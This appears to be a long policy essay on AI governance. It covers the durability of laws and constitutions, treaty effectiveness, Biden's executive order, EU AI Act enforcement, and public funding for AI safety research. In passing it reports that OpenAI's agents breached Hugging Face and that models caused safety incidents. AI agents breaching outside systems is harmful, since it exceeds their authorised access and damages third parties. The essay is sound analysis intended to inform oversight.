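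The author later became less critical. After talking to people in Washington, he thought it might be fine to start a conversation with other risks before bringing up extinction. A note on the post now says that it does not fully represent his views. He also reports hearing that some of the harms he feared had happened, but he does not give the details needed to check this.

A pause could also harm people alive today if AGI would have saved lives. A commenter on Tabarrok's post notes that about 0.7% of the world's population dies each year, and argues that a one-year pause would therefore have to reduce the risk of extinction by at least 0.7 percentage points to benefit people alive today. Kokotajlo guesses that a one-year pause right around the arrival of AGI would improve the odds of a good outcome by at least ten percentage points. The commenter puts the whole risk at not much more than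 10%, so he doubts that any intervention could help that much. But 0.7 points is a high estimate of the harm from a pause, because AGI would have to prevent nearly every death immediately for the harm to be that large.

### Critics who reject the AGI framing

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) sets out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates how algorithms affect people's rights. The group takes long-term risks seriously but objects to making AGI the centre of the debate. It thinks this treats AGI's arrival as a fact that policy must adapt to, when governments could choose to promote or avoid it. It also objects to calculations in which a 1% risk to virtually endless future generations outweighs any harm to people today. Such probabilities come from asking experts about something unprecedented, not from repeated trials like coin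 tosses. Rights and dignity are also hard to quantify, so the calculation looks neutral but favours moral views that people can express in numbers.

The complaint about inevitability does not apply to Barnett and Scher, who propose a halt that assumes governments can stop AGI. Concern about extinction also does not depend on counting future generations. A 1% chance of killing the eight billion people now alive is an expected 80 million deaths. Critics can still dispute the 1%, but governments often have to prepare for dangers whose probability cannot be estimated from past events.

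Loi and colleagues also suggest that human rights violations could erode democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against existential threats. They think longtermists neglect such complicated causal chains, though they say the claim needs more research. This argument resembles Leicht's case for protecting accountable government, and it gives people worried about AGI a reason to support AlgorithmWatch's work.

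They also argue that long-term risk is a convenient subject for AI companies, because profits continue if AI remains controllable and no longer matter if it doesn't. This argument was more convincing in 2025 than it is now. Several bills before Congress would let officials suspend a model that earns money, and export controls have already forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models temporarily.

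Milton Mueller's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, calls AGI an illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance. Malone's summary for the Georgia Institute of Technology describes the alternative as specific policies, with doctors regulating medical AI and lawyers handling AI and copyright. Such rules don't require a definition of AGI, and they suit harms that a profession already understands. But a general-purpose model can also do harm outside every profession's responsibility. For example, rules for medicine and copyright would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaching Hugging Face.

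Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* likewise describes AGI as a distraction from better-defined goals. It cites a poll by the AAAI, an association of AI researchers, in which 77% preferred designing AI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing AGI directly. But a few companies can pursue AGI whatever researchers want. Many people who fear AGI would also have given the same answer as the 77%.

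Some evidence suggests that talk of extinction does not distract the public from AI's current harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how different accounts of AI risk affect people's concerns. They ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digitalisation initiative of Zurich's universities. Participants remained very concerned about current problems even after reading dramatic warnings. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites the study in arguing that people should generally assume such claims of distraction are false. That goes further than the experiments, which measured public opinion, not how legislators spend their time or how foundations spend their money.

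Superintelligence rarely came up in the UN submissions that the CeSIA post searched, which suggests that official debate is not preoccupied with AGI. Critics may have a better case about research funding. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. To show that this took money from work on present harms, they would need evidence that the foundation would otherwise have paid for such work.

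## Do laws and founding texts last, and are they obeyed?

The arguments for binding rules and for founding documents both depend on the text still being in force when AGI arrives, and on developers and governments obeying it. AI laws are too new to provide much evidence, but researchers have measured how long other policies and constitutions last, and whether treaties change what governments do.

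### Policies that barely passed

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied more than 800 policies that American states have put to a referendum since 1900 and that came within 2.5 percentage points of the vote share they needed, usually 50%. A proposal that wins 51% probably differs little from one that wins 49%, so if many more of the winners are in force decades later, the likely reason is that they won. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

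A hundred years after a close vote, just under 80% of the policies that barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that barely failed. Many of the failed proposals became law in the first few years or decades, after which the numbers levelled off. Winning the vote raised the chance that a policy was in force a century later by about 40 percentage points. This figure reflects both how long policies last and whether they would have been adopted anyway, because the failed proposals show what would have happened without a win. People who estimate the value of campaigns had typically assumed that a win added about five years of the policy. Freitas-Groff thinks the average is probably at least 100 years, though he bases that number on a projection beyond the period he studied.

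His explanation is that interest in an issue is unusually high around a referendum and then falls, so the losing side finds it hard to reopen the question. He found no evidence that voters changed their minds or that policies created their own support. Policies that had received a lot of news coverage or directly affected many people were less durable.

This is a bad sign for AI laws, because interest in AI is growing and wealthy companies have a reason to keep the subject under debate. Winning also matters less when a proposal is popular enough to pass later. For proposals with more than 55% support, Freitas-Groff estimates that the effect of winning is about a quarter smaller after a century. He also found that policies that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form, so losing a vote on something negotiable, such as the size of a fine, may matter less than his main figure suggests.

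AGI may arrive within years or decades, however, and winning or losing a vote makes the most difference soon afterward, before the losing side has had time to try again. Whether a law survives until 2126 hardly matters if its purpose is to be in force in 2032.

A policy can also remain in force after it stops being useful. Freitas-Groff suggests that policies last so long that technology may end their usefulness before politics does. An AI law that covers models above a fixed threshold of computing power could remain in force for decades, and so count as a success in his data, while companies build dangerous models below the threshold.

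### How long constitutions last

A founding document for AGI has more in common with a constitution than with a state law. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton traced all 792 national constitutions they could identify between 1789 and 2006, excluding Britain's unwritten one. They considered a constitution to have "died" when a government suspended it or replaced it without following the constitution's amendment procedure. Of the 792, 518 had been replaced, 82 had been suspended and 192 were still in force.

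National constitutions lasted 17 years on average. Half ended within 18 years, about 7% lasted less than two, and only 19% reached 50. Average lifespans ranged from about 10 years in Africa and 12 in Latin America to 32 in Western Europe, and they have become shorter since the First World War. *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, a later book by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, revised the age by which half had ended to 19 years. The American Constitution has lasted far longer than most, so it is a poor guide to what the drafters of an AGI charter should expect.

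*Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (Elkins, 2009) reports that the risk of a constitution ending rises until it is about fifteen years old and then falls. If the risk were constant, a text with a median life of 18 years would have about a 68% chance of lasting ten, which may be long enough for a charter written shortly before AGI. Defeat in war, coups and changes of regime raise the risk, and the arrival of AGI could be a shock of that size.

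Ease of amendment made one of the largest differences to how long a constitution lasted. Elkins and colleagues estimated it from each constitution's amendment procedure, adjusting for other reasons why countries amend their constitutions. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend. Constitutions also lasted longer if a court had the power to interpret them and, in democracies only, if the public had ratified them.

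They explain this by looking at what ambitious leaders do. A president who wants to get around a constitutional limit can amend the text, get a court to reinterpret it, or throw it out. If amendment is too hard, the president is more likely to throw it out. Brazil's constitution of 1934 would have stopped Getúlio Vargas from being re-elected in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and wrote another. Presidents of Argentina, Brazil and Colombia later faced similar limits but were able to remove them by amendment, so their constitutions survived.

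Supporters of adaptable AI institutions can cite the 70% figure, but the Latin American cases should worry them. If an AGI treaty requires two-thirds of the votes to release a model's weights, and a dominant member can amend that requirement, the treaty may last because it no longer prevents anything. Mexico's constitution shows that a text can last and still constrain leaders. It has limited presidents to one term since 1917, which Elkins and colleagues attribute to its great legitimacy.

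They also explain how a document can restrain someone who commands an army. Citizens and rival politicians can resist a leader if they act together, but each is afraid of acting alone. A written limit helps because everyone can see when the leader has crossed it, and each expects others to object. This supports putting clear numerical limits in an AI treaty, even crude ones. Whether a training run used ten times the permitted computing power is harder for a government to dispute than whether a model is "dangerous".

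*The Endurance of National Constitutions* names three features that help a constitution last: flexibility, detail, and the inclusion of many groups in writing it. The American Constitution has little of any of them, so a text can last for centuries without them. A more basic limit of the comparison with AGI is that a constitution binds people within one country, where courts, police and elections help enforce it, whereas an AGI treaty would have to bind governments.

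### Whether treaties work

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviews hundreds of studies that tried to measure whether treaties achieve their aims. According to Hoffman's own account for Democracy Without Borders, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, the project took ten years. The team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties. They could statistically pool the results of 82 of these in a meta-analysis.

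The treaties dealt with trade and finance, security, maritime issues, humanitarian crises, human rights or the environment. Only those on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a brief for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman add that some treaties were associated with harm. For example, researchers found worse human rights practices and more child labour after countries joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them.

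Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion were the only feature of a treaty's design associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. That matters for AI because governments find transparency much easier to accept than penalties. A treaty that only required countries to report large training runs would rely on transparency, for which this study found no benefit.

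The result on enforcement is a correlation, however. Governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to obey, in which case adding penalties to an AGI treaty would help less than the study suggests. Trade treaties are also easier to enforce, regardless of their wording. If one country breaks its promise to lower tariffs, the others can raise theirs, which hurts the offender and often pleases their own industries. Punishing a country for training a forbidden model brings no similar benefit.

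Countries that make advanced chips could create something similar by selling only to countries that obey the treaty. This would work best against a country that depends on imported chips, and less well against the United States or a China that could make its own.

The sample also includes only treaties with more than two parties, so it leaves out the arms-control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. An agreement between the United States and China to limit AI would be closer to those, because each side would have a strong interest in watching the other and could respond to cheating by resuming its own development. Poirier and Hoffman find some evidence that treaties negotiated in smaller groups have larger effects, perhaps because the text doesn't have to be weakened as much to satisfy everyone. This is mildly encouraging for a deal between a few leading AI countries.

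Poirier and Hoffman conclude that, outside trade and finance, future treaties without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the effort. That is stronger than the evidence allows. A study that finds no measurable effect may have too little data to detect one, and an effect too small to show up in averages could still justify the effort if the treaty reduced the risk of extinction. But anyone who proposes an AGI treaty that relies on oversight alone has to explain why it would do better than the treaties in the sample.

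Studies found the largest treaty effects when they measured from the date of signing, much smaller effects from ratification, and none from the date a treaty entered into force. Hoffman takes this to mean that treaties work mostly by changing what governments consider normal, which would make much of their effect indirect. Governments may also prepare to comply as soon as they sign, leaving little change to measure later.

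### An order that lasted fifteen months

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued on 30 October 2023, was the first American measure to place requirements specifically on frontier developers. It used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to require companies to notify the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

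Trump could revoke Biden's executive order on AI with only a signature, because a president can cancel a predecessor's orders without asking Congress. Presidents seldom do so. Freitas-Groff mentions research that found even lower repeal rates for executive orders than for the policies he studied. But most orders attract little attention, whereas Republicans had promised in their 2024 platform to repeal this one. The repeal fits Freitas-Groff's account of why some policies do not last.

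The duty to report ended with the order, and the Commerce Department dropped its plan for a permanent reporting rule. By then, nobody had tested whether companies would obey such a rule when doing so harmed their interests, because it only required them to provide information and did not allow officials to stop anything.

The US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department announced within days of the order, outlasted the order. In 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models. In June 2025 the new administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on national security and on helping American industry, but the government still had an office that could test frontier models. When members of Congress drafted the SAFE AI Act in 2026, they could give new powers to CAISI instead of creating an agency.

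It is harder to say how much of this resulted from the order. Britain set up a similar institute that same autumn, and the Commerce Department might have done the same without the order. CAISI is also small, with a tenth of the British institute's funding, and it may have survived the change of government partly because an office with so little power gives people little reason to oppose it.

The order's threshold outlasted the order. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the FRONTIER Act and the earlier bill from Hawley and Blumenthal all use 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model. Legislators could have chosen a different number, as the EU did in December 2023 when it chose 10²⁵, which covers models trained with a tenth as much computing. American drafters probably copied the order because its number was familiar and developers had already accepted it as a reference point. They would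 probably have used computing power anyway, so the order's contribution was the particular number, which determines which models the laws cover.

After its repeal, Biden's order followed the pattern expected of the hypothetical testing law. It left behind the institute and the threshold, which have not yet prevented anything. Whether they ever do depends on legislators, who have not yet passed a federal law.

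### The EU AI Act before and after it passed

The EU's AI Act is harder to undo, because changing it requires the European Parliament and the member states' governments to agree. In 2021, *What is the EU AI Act and why should you care* predicted few major changes to the Act once it passed, unless AI began "rapidly and visibly transforming society", in which case the Commission would probably propose large updates.

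The EU AI Act changed a great deal before it passed. Every definition in the 2021 proposal assumed that AI was specialised, so the draft barely dealt with the kind of system that could become AGI. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, legislators worked on rules for general-purpose models. In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy objected, as did two European AI companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. For a while the rules seemed likely to be dropped, but the agreement reached that December kept them. Companies whose models pose a "systemic risk" have to evaluate them, test them against attacks, manage the risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

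The prediction was about the finished law, so none of this contradicts it. But the drafting period was valuable, because the provisions that matter most for AGI were not in the first draft and were nearly removed from the last one. As with the UN Charter, people who wanted to shape the text had to do it before governments adopted it.

The prediction was less accurate afterwards. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and less than two years later the EU amended it with a package called the AI Omnibus. The package delayed the rules for high-risk systems, which were the core of the 2021 proposal, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually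 explicit images of people without their consent.

The author's exception was about legislators updating the law in response to a more powerful technology. AI had become more visible by then, but the delays don't fit this exception because they gave companies more time to comply with rules written for an earlier technology. The new ban fits better. In January 2026 the Commission had opened an investigation into the social network X after sexually explicit images made with its AI tool Grok appeared there.

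A count of repealed laws would miss such delays. The high-risk rules are still in the Act, but they bind nobody until the new date, which governments could postpone again. When enforcement of the rest began in August 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, called the Act a "durable framework", according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, although part of its timetable had already slipped.

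### A year of duties without penalties

The rules for general-purpose AI took effect on schedule. Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone until a year later. That year provides a small test of whether companies obey the law when they face no immediate prospect of punishment.

Many of the largest AI companies have at least formally committed to the voluntary code of practice, which sets out how to comply with the EU AI Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta did not sign, though the law still applies to it. A signature doesn't prove that a company did what the code requires. And because penalties were already scheduled, even this year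 doesn't show whether companies would obey a law that had none.

Other companies did much less. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, wrote to more than 30 companies after enforcement began. They had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks about compliance. Some may have had an excuse, because the Act gives providers until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before its duties began. Still, publishing a summary is one of the Act's lighter duties and far less burdensome than delaying a release.

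Since August 2026 the Commission has had much stronger powers. It can evaluate models and restrict access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also demand documents, order changes, and fine a provider €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million for a breach. The American draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act set its penalty at $1 million per violation.

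The AI Office used its new powers within a month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. The Office asked about training data, and it also asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

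These are early steps, and asking questions is much easier than withdrawing a popular model. The July breach of Hugging Face also exposed a weakness in detection. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complaining that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post. The same article reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which national office would be the contact point for enforcement. The delay mainly affects the high-risk rules, because the AI Office supervises general-purpose models itself.

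Foreign pressure could make the Commission more cautious. Soares reports that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". The fine shows that the Commission will sometimes punish an American company anyway. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. If she is right, companies are now learning how much of the law they can ignore without being punished.

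### Durability and obedience

Rules that last longer are not always better obeyed. The Convention on the Rights of the Child has been in force since 1990, yet studies associate it with more child labour. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its two best models to comply with export controls that lasted less than three weeks.

How long a text lasts depends largely on who has to agree to remove it. One president could cancel Biden's order, while several institutions had to agree to amend the AI Act, and each permanent member of the Security Council can block changes to the UN Charter. Public attention, wars and changes of regime make a text less likely to last. An amendment procedure helps a text last because it gives people who dislike one rule a reason to keep the rest.

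Obedience depends more on what happens when someone breaks the rule. Evidence from treaties suggests that penalties matter, and evidence from constitutions suggests that people must also be able to recognise a violation and expect others to act on it. A regulator with staff and legal powers can meet both needs. The AI Office had the same rules to work with in 2025 and 2026, but it could not compel companies to answer until 2026.

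The two aims conflict when the people who can amend a rule are the ones it restrains. A drafter can reduce the conflict by making some provisions harder to amend than others. Technical definitions, such as the computing threshold, should be easy for a regulator to update. Removing the power to halt a model, or the penalty for ignoring a halt order, should require a much larger majority. But a government in a race would want to remove those provisions most, and if it can't reach the required majority, it may discard the whole text, as Vargas did.

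## Does policy move research money and people?

A government can influence AGI research without imposing rules on developers, by choosing which work to fund. This lowers the risk only if researchers switch to the work it funds and that work makes AGI safer. The best evidence on whether researchers switch comes from medicine, where governments fund much of the research and keep records of who applied.

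### The price of a change of subject

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, often lets scientists propose their own topics. It also holds competitions for work on topics it has chosen, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used these competitions to estimate how much money it takes to get a scientist to change topics.

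Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, used data on how much money each competition offered, how closely its topic matched each scientist's earlier publications, and who entered. If scientists enter competitions far from their own field only when the prize is large, the size of the prize can be used to estimate what the move would cost them. Myers puts the cost of a 30% change in topic at roughly $4 million, much more than the NIH awards under any of its common grants. Dinerstein (2019), in *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, illustrates a change of that size with a scientist who switches from developing a vaccine against one virus to developing one against another, but keeps the same research animal and approach.

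An early abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts the price of what Myers calls "a qualitatively small difference" at an extra $1 million a year, or four times the usual funding. The extra money also comes to $4 million over a typical four-year grant. Dinerstein reports a premium of only about 65%, which is hard to reconcile with a fourfold increase, so the exact price is uncertain.

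Familiarity with a topic mattered much more than the size of the prize in whether scientists applied to a competition. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) compares scientists by how closely their past work matched a competition's topic. Being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times as much effect on the chance of applying as being at the 80th percentile.

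Myers also checked whether winning changed what scientists did. He compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, by 16–24% according to Dinerstein, and their papers moved closer to the topic the NIH had chosen. Both effects faded after four to five years. The winners' papers did not appear in better journals, so the grants seem to have produced more research of about the same quality. The published version of the study adds that such grants may attract more productive scientists, which may more than cover the extra cost.

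These results suggest that a government funding AI safety should start with researchers in closely related fields. Someone who studies why image-recognition systems fail on unusual pictures could switch, without learning a new discipline, to studying why language models mislead their users. Students are another good choice because they have not yet specialised. A three-year grant may have little lasting effect if the recipient then returns to an earlier subject.

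The price of getting researchers to change subject may not be the same in AI. A biomedical scientist who changes subject may need new equipment and new animals, whereas an AI researcher can often use the same computers and programming skills. But if this makes it easy to move from ordinary machine learning to safety, it also makes it easy to move back. A company that offers a safety researcher twice the salary to make models more capable is asking for a small change of subject, and Myers's results suggest that people accept small changes most readily.

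### When Washington restricted stem-cell research

In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal money for research on human embryonic stem cells, but only on cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still use non-federal money to study newer lines, which many of them considered more promising.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the effect by counting citations. They traced the later papers, from the United States and elsewhere, that cited 16 important stem-cell papers published before the policy. Because the American share could have changed for other reasons, such as the spread of science to more countries, they did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. RNA interference was also a 1998 breakthrough pioneered in the United States, but the policy did not affect it. The estimated effect is the change in American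 stem-cell work relative to foreign work, after allowing for the corresponding change in RNA interference.

American follow-on research fell by about 51% in 2001, when the new administration's plans were still uncertain for much of the year. It was down about 59% in 2002 and 2003, but only 29% on average from 2004 to 2007. By 2007, Furman and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between American and foreign output.

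The recovery came mainly from researchers with other options. Scientists at the 25 top-ranked American universities recovered almost completely, and work with foreign partners suffered less than purely American work. *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, an opinion piece in The Scientist, argues that the limits increased stem-cell funding by drawing in state governments, industry and philanthropists. But state money cannot explain how the recovery began, because Furman and colleagues found that little of it had arrived by then.

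The size of the fall is less certain than the pattern. Foreign laboratories may have worked faster because the Americans were held back, in which case the gap overstates how much American research shrank. When Furman and colleagues used other stem-cell research as the comparison, they found a significant American decline only in 2002 and 2003. They trust that comparison less because scientists who lost money for embryonic cells could switch to adult or animal cells, so the policy affected both kinds of research.

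In *How to Impede Technological Progress*, the economist Matt Clancy describes "reverse push" policies, which slow a technology down by making some kinds of research more expensive. A government worried about AGI could try this by refusing to fund research that makes AI more capable. It would probably achieve little, because private companies pay for frontier AI. University researchers without rich partners would lose the most, and they are also the people best placed to check the companies' claims.

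The stem-cell case is more relevant to cuts in safety funding. A government that withdrew its money could lose half of the work within a year or two. The strongest groups would find other support, but if they took as long as the stem-cell scientists did, AGI might arrive before they caught up. The stem-cell researchers wanted to continue and looked for ways around the limits, whereas the NIH had to lure the scientists Myers studied away from their own topics. Some AI safety researchers likewise want to do the work already but cannot find a salary. Funding them should cost much less than persuading a successful scientist to change topics.

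### Public money for AI safety

Britain provides the clearest figures. Its AI Security Institute tests leading models before release, advises officials and pays for outside research. Its parent government department, DSIT, planned to give it £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. That is a small cut followed by a freeze, so inflation would have reduced what the institute could do.

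The government changed course in October 2026, pledging an additional £120 million for the institute on top of other spending on security, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The announcement followed a series of incidents involving models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The article does not say how long the money will last. If it is spread over the three financial years from 2027/28 and adds to the earlier plan, the annual budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million.

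This is roughly what supporters of building institutions early would expect, since ministers alarmed by the incidents could fund a body that already had staff and methods. But ministers might have created a new body if none had existed, as the same package includes £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab that did not yet exist.

Bullock estimates that CAISI, the American institute, has a tenth of the British institute's funding, which would be about £6 million a year. Developers spend far more. Anthropic has reportedly committed $518 billion to computing over a decade, an average of about $52 billion a year. At $1.30 to the pound, that is more than 600 times the British institute's £60 million, but it compares a safety budget with the cost of running an entire business. A fairer comparison would use what developers spend on safety research, but they seldom publish that figure, and each company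 would decide for itself what to count as safety.

Not all of the money in public programmes is public or new. In February 2026, the UK government announced in the press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* that more than £27 million was available through the institute's Alignment Project. The project funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend, and its first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Other supporters include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, several charitable funders, an Australian government institute and two British public research funders.

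How much of the £27 million is new depends on what each supporter would otherwise have done with its money. OpenAI might have spent its £5.6 million on its own alignment research, in which case the project only redirected that money. A foundation that already funds AI safety might have given the same sum to a university. Money from a general science budget is more likely to be new to the field, though it leaves less for other science. If OpenAI's share and a further £5 million would have gone to safety anyway, the project added about £16.4 million. The press release does not break down the other contributions, so nobody can calculate the true figure from it.

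Moving money can still be useful. OpenAI chooses which questions its own employees study, while the project gives its grants to outside researchers, who may find it easier than employees to publish a result that embarrasses a company. But researchers who hope for another grant may hesitate to offend a firm that provides a fifth of the fund, and an employee of Google DeepMind sits on the advisory board. A government can weaken the incentive to avoid offending funders by paying a larger share of the fund.

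If it costs $4 million to get one biomedical scientist to change subject by 30%, £27 million would move about nine. The Alignment Project paid for 60 projects, so its researchers were probably either closer to the field already or much cheaper to move. The first explanation fits Myers's results, but it also means some of these researchers might have done similar work without the grant.

Myers noticed that almost no major science agency explicitly pays for the cost of changing fields, such as time to retrain. The Alignment Project partly addresses this by offering access to computing and advice from the institute's scientists as well as money, which could help a mathematician or neuroscientist get started. Its advisory board includes a professor of psychology and a specialist in the theory of computing, which suggests the institute wants to attract people from other fields.

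The institute has a smaller programme for people who work on misuse and the protection of critical systems. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million fund with grants of up to £200,000, enough for at least 25 projects. A grant of that size could pay a junior researcher for a couple of years, but it is unlikely to persuade the head of a large laboratory to change direction. The AI Security Institute says on its website that it has made more than £15 million in grant funding available, but this figure does not measure what the research achieved.

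Some of the largest sums come as credits rather than cash. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the new British biosecurity programme up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. Credits probably cost a company less than their face value, especially when it has spare computing capacity. They are useful to scientists who need those models, but they cannot pay salaries, and they encourage a public laboratory to depend on companies that the government may need to regulate.

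### Fellows, officials and the companies that hire them

Fellowships, like research grants, bring people into the field. TechCongress and the Horizon Fellowship place people with technical knowledge in American government offices, while MATS trains new AI safety researchers. These programs are mostly private, but public institutions can host the fellows and later hire them.

The figures on how many fellows stay in the field come mainly from the programmes themselves, which need good results to attract donors. Even an accurate figure could overstate a programme's effect. If 80 of 100 fellows still work on AI policy three years later, but so do 60 of 100 equally good applicants who were turned away, the fellowship added 20 people, not 80. Myers's method for grants would work here too. A programme could compare the careers of applicants who narrowly won a place with those of applicants who narrowly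 missed one.

Tracing a decision to a fellow is even harder, because congressional staff write bills and briefings in a politician's name and several people usually edit the same text. Ash Carter's influence on the Nunn–Lugar programme is uncertain even though a foundation president arranged briefings with senators, and new fellows seldom have that kind of help. The political-capital argument faces the same difficulty.

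There is better evidence that unstable policy drives people away. After a temporary ban on federal funding disrupted stem-cell research again, a journal published a survey of 370 researchers. California Healthline's *Survey* reports that 50 (about 14%) were delaying plans for embryonic stem-cell work, 34 (9%) were moving away from it and 44 (12%) said that uncertainty was getting in the way. These are stated intentions, and some of the 34 may have changed their minds when the money returned. But losing one researcher in eleven would be noticeable in a field as small as AI safety. Britain's four-year budget gives its institute's staff some protection against unstable policy, while CAISI's staff have already been through one change of priorities.

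People also move between governments and developers. Paul Christiano, who had led safety research at OpenAI and then founded a research nonprofit, became head of AI safety at the US institute in 2024. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, left the institute and joined Anthropic. These cases don't show how common moves in either direction are.

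Governments gain from hiring people who know how developers build and test models, since that knowledge is hard to get elsewhere. When an official leaves for a developer, the effect depends on the new job. A former tester who reviews a company's models before release may be closer to an important decision than any official is, while one who helps the company train stronger models uses skills learned in government to speed up development. Government testing may suffer even before anyone leaves, if testers who hope to work for a developer avoid making trouble for it.

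An institute also has to keep replacing the people it loses. If one in five leaves each year, only about a third of the original staff remain after five years (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Their replacements can learn the written procedures, but they will not have seen the earlier models or made the same mistakes. A government that wants experienced testers in an emergency therefore has to treat salaries and working conditions as part of its AI policy. If it pays only for training, the people it trains may mostly go to AI companies, which can afford to offer more.

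### Does more safety research lower the risk?

Critics of AI safety research object that it can also make AI more capable, so a government that pays for it may bring AGI closer. They often cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017. They developed it partly because people find it hard to write down exactly what they want from an AI. OpenAI later used the method for ChatGPT, whose success brought a great deal of money into the industry.

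Safety work can speed up development. It makes a model follow instructions better, so more customers pay for it, and the company can spend the revenue on a larger model. It may fix a fault that kept the company from releasing a product. Researchers who learn how a model works inside may also find ways to improve it, and a test for dangerous abilities can become a target for engineers who want to build those abilities.

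The British government presents faster adoption as a benefit. When it announced the Alignment Project, it called lack of trust one of the biggest barriers to using AI and described alignment research as a way to remove it. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), ministers likewise expect the October security package to give investors confidence and increase adoption. If more hospitals used an existing model, that alone would not bring AGI closer, but the money they pay for it could.

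Supporters of safety research reply that developers would have found the commercially useful methods anyway. Every company that sells a chatbot wants it to follow instructions, so a grant for that work might bring the discovery forward by only a few months. This is plausible, but if companies would have done the work without help, the grant did not make AI much safer either. Public money is therefore better spent on problems that companies have less reason to solve, such as proving that a model is hiding an ability its developer would rather not find.

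Another reply is that safety research can be worthwhile even when it speeds up AGI, as long as it speeds up safety more. Suppose that at the present pace AGI is eight years away and a reliable way of controlling it is ten years away, so AGI comes two years too early. Two projects that a budget would list as alignment research could change that gap in opposite directions. A project that brings control forward by two years and AGI by six months cuts the gap to six months, while one that brings control forward by six months and AGI by a year widens it to two and a half years.

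Nobody can measure these numbers beforehand, so funders have to judge from the kind of work. Research on detecting deception, limiting what an untrusted model can do, or securing model weights seems less likely to produce a more capable model than research on following instructions. Funders can also ask for sensitive results to stay unpublished, although secrecy makes it harder for other scientists to find mistakes. Small public budgets are only partly reassuring. The British institute's £60 million could never buy much computing compared with a developer's billions, but the 2017 method was an idea, and a good idea can spread through the industry at little cost.

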